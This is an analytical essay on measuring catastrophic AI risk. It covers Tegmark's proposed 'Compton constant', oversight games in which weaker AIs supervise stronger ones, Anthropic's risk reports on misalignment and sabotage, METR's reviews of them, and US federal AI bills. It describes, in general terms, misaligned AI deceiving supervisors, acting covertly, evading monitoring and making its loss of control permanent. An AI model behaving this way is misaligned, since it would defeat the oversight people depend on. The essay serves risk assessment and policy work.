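The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who reportedly set a wartime limit of three in a million on the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark argued in 2025 that it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems. He thought that if several companies published a figure, the results could create the political will for international safety rules.

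Tegmark and three colleagues tried to quantify part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one, and measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They estimated that if the stronger AI were rated 400 points higher, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three others. Tegmark put the Compton constant at around 90%.

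The game results are weak evidence for the value of the constant. A supervisor loses a round by missing a deception, but to cause a catastrophe, a real system would also need a reason to deceive, an opportunity to do serious harm and a way to make its control permanent. Those are the later steps in arguments such as Carlsmith's.

The constant is an estimate, so a regulator would still have to choose a limit for it. Compton's figure would be an extremely strict limit. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which is 400 times Compton's figure.

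Model error makes such a strict limit almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, more than 30 times Compton's limit. A regulator could set a looser limit, such as 1 in 1,000, but would be accepting 8.3 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

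Supporters of explicit limits can reply that society accepts some level of risk whether or not anybody writes it down. Stating that level as a number lets the people who would bear the risk object to it. Bayesian threshold models could show which assumptions put a system above or below the limit, though people would still argue about the assumptions.

### Anthropic's claim and METR's reviews

Anthropic's August 2026 report is an example of how a company argues that a risk is acceptable when there is no agreed probability limit. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's three main subjects are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that an AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend.

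Anthropic had practised this kind of assessment a year earlier. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

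By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page report. The company also revised its view of some chemical and biological risks after it discovered an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. It made this second revision because it had been wrong about its safeguards, not because a model's capabilities had changed.

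Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent less pervasive misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is useful because reviewing an AI's actions afterwards can limit reversible harm, but someone has to block an irreversible act before it happens.

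On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or on training that gives models the right aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

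If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable successor needs a new safety argument. A low estimate of risk is also weak evidence if the method would probably produce one even when the risk was high. Suppose a method gives a low estimate 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. After seeing a low estimate, someone who began with even odds should be only 60% confident that the risk is low.

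Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. Even with extensive non-public data, METR could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold, although a capability threshold is supposed to be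 easier to check than a probability.

### Federal bills in the United States

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

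| Proposal | Main approach to assessment and approval |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, with power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

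Requiring approval before release would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as in aviation, where a regulator must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. If the government instead had the power to block dangerous models, it would have to find the danger first. Either way, officials would need some view of how much risk is acceptable, and they would face the same shortage of reliable probabilities and informative tests as METR.

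Placing evaluators inside companies could give officials better evidence and let them see models before release. Early access matters for irreversible risks because a dangerous system could cause harm or be stolen while its developer is still using it internally, before a rule that applies only at release takes effect.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability encourages a company to prevent harm it could afford to pay for, but it works less well for the largest disasters. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but that the cap does not limit the damage. After a permanent catastrophe there might be no court, company or claimant left, so liability cannot replace deciding beforehand which risks to forbid. Most of the SAFE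 AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.
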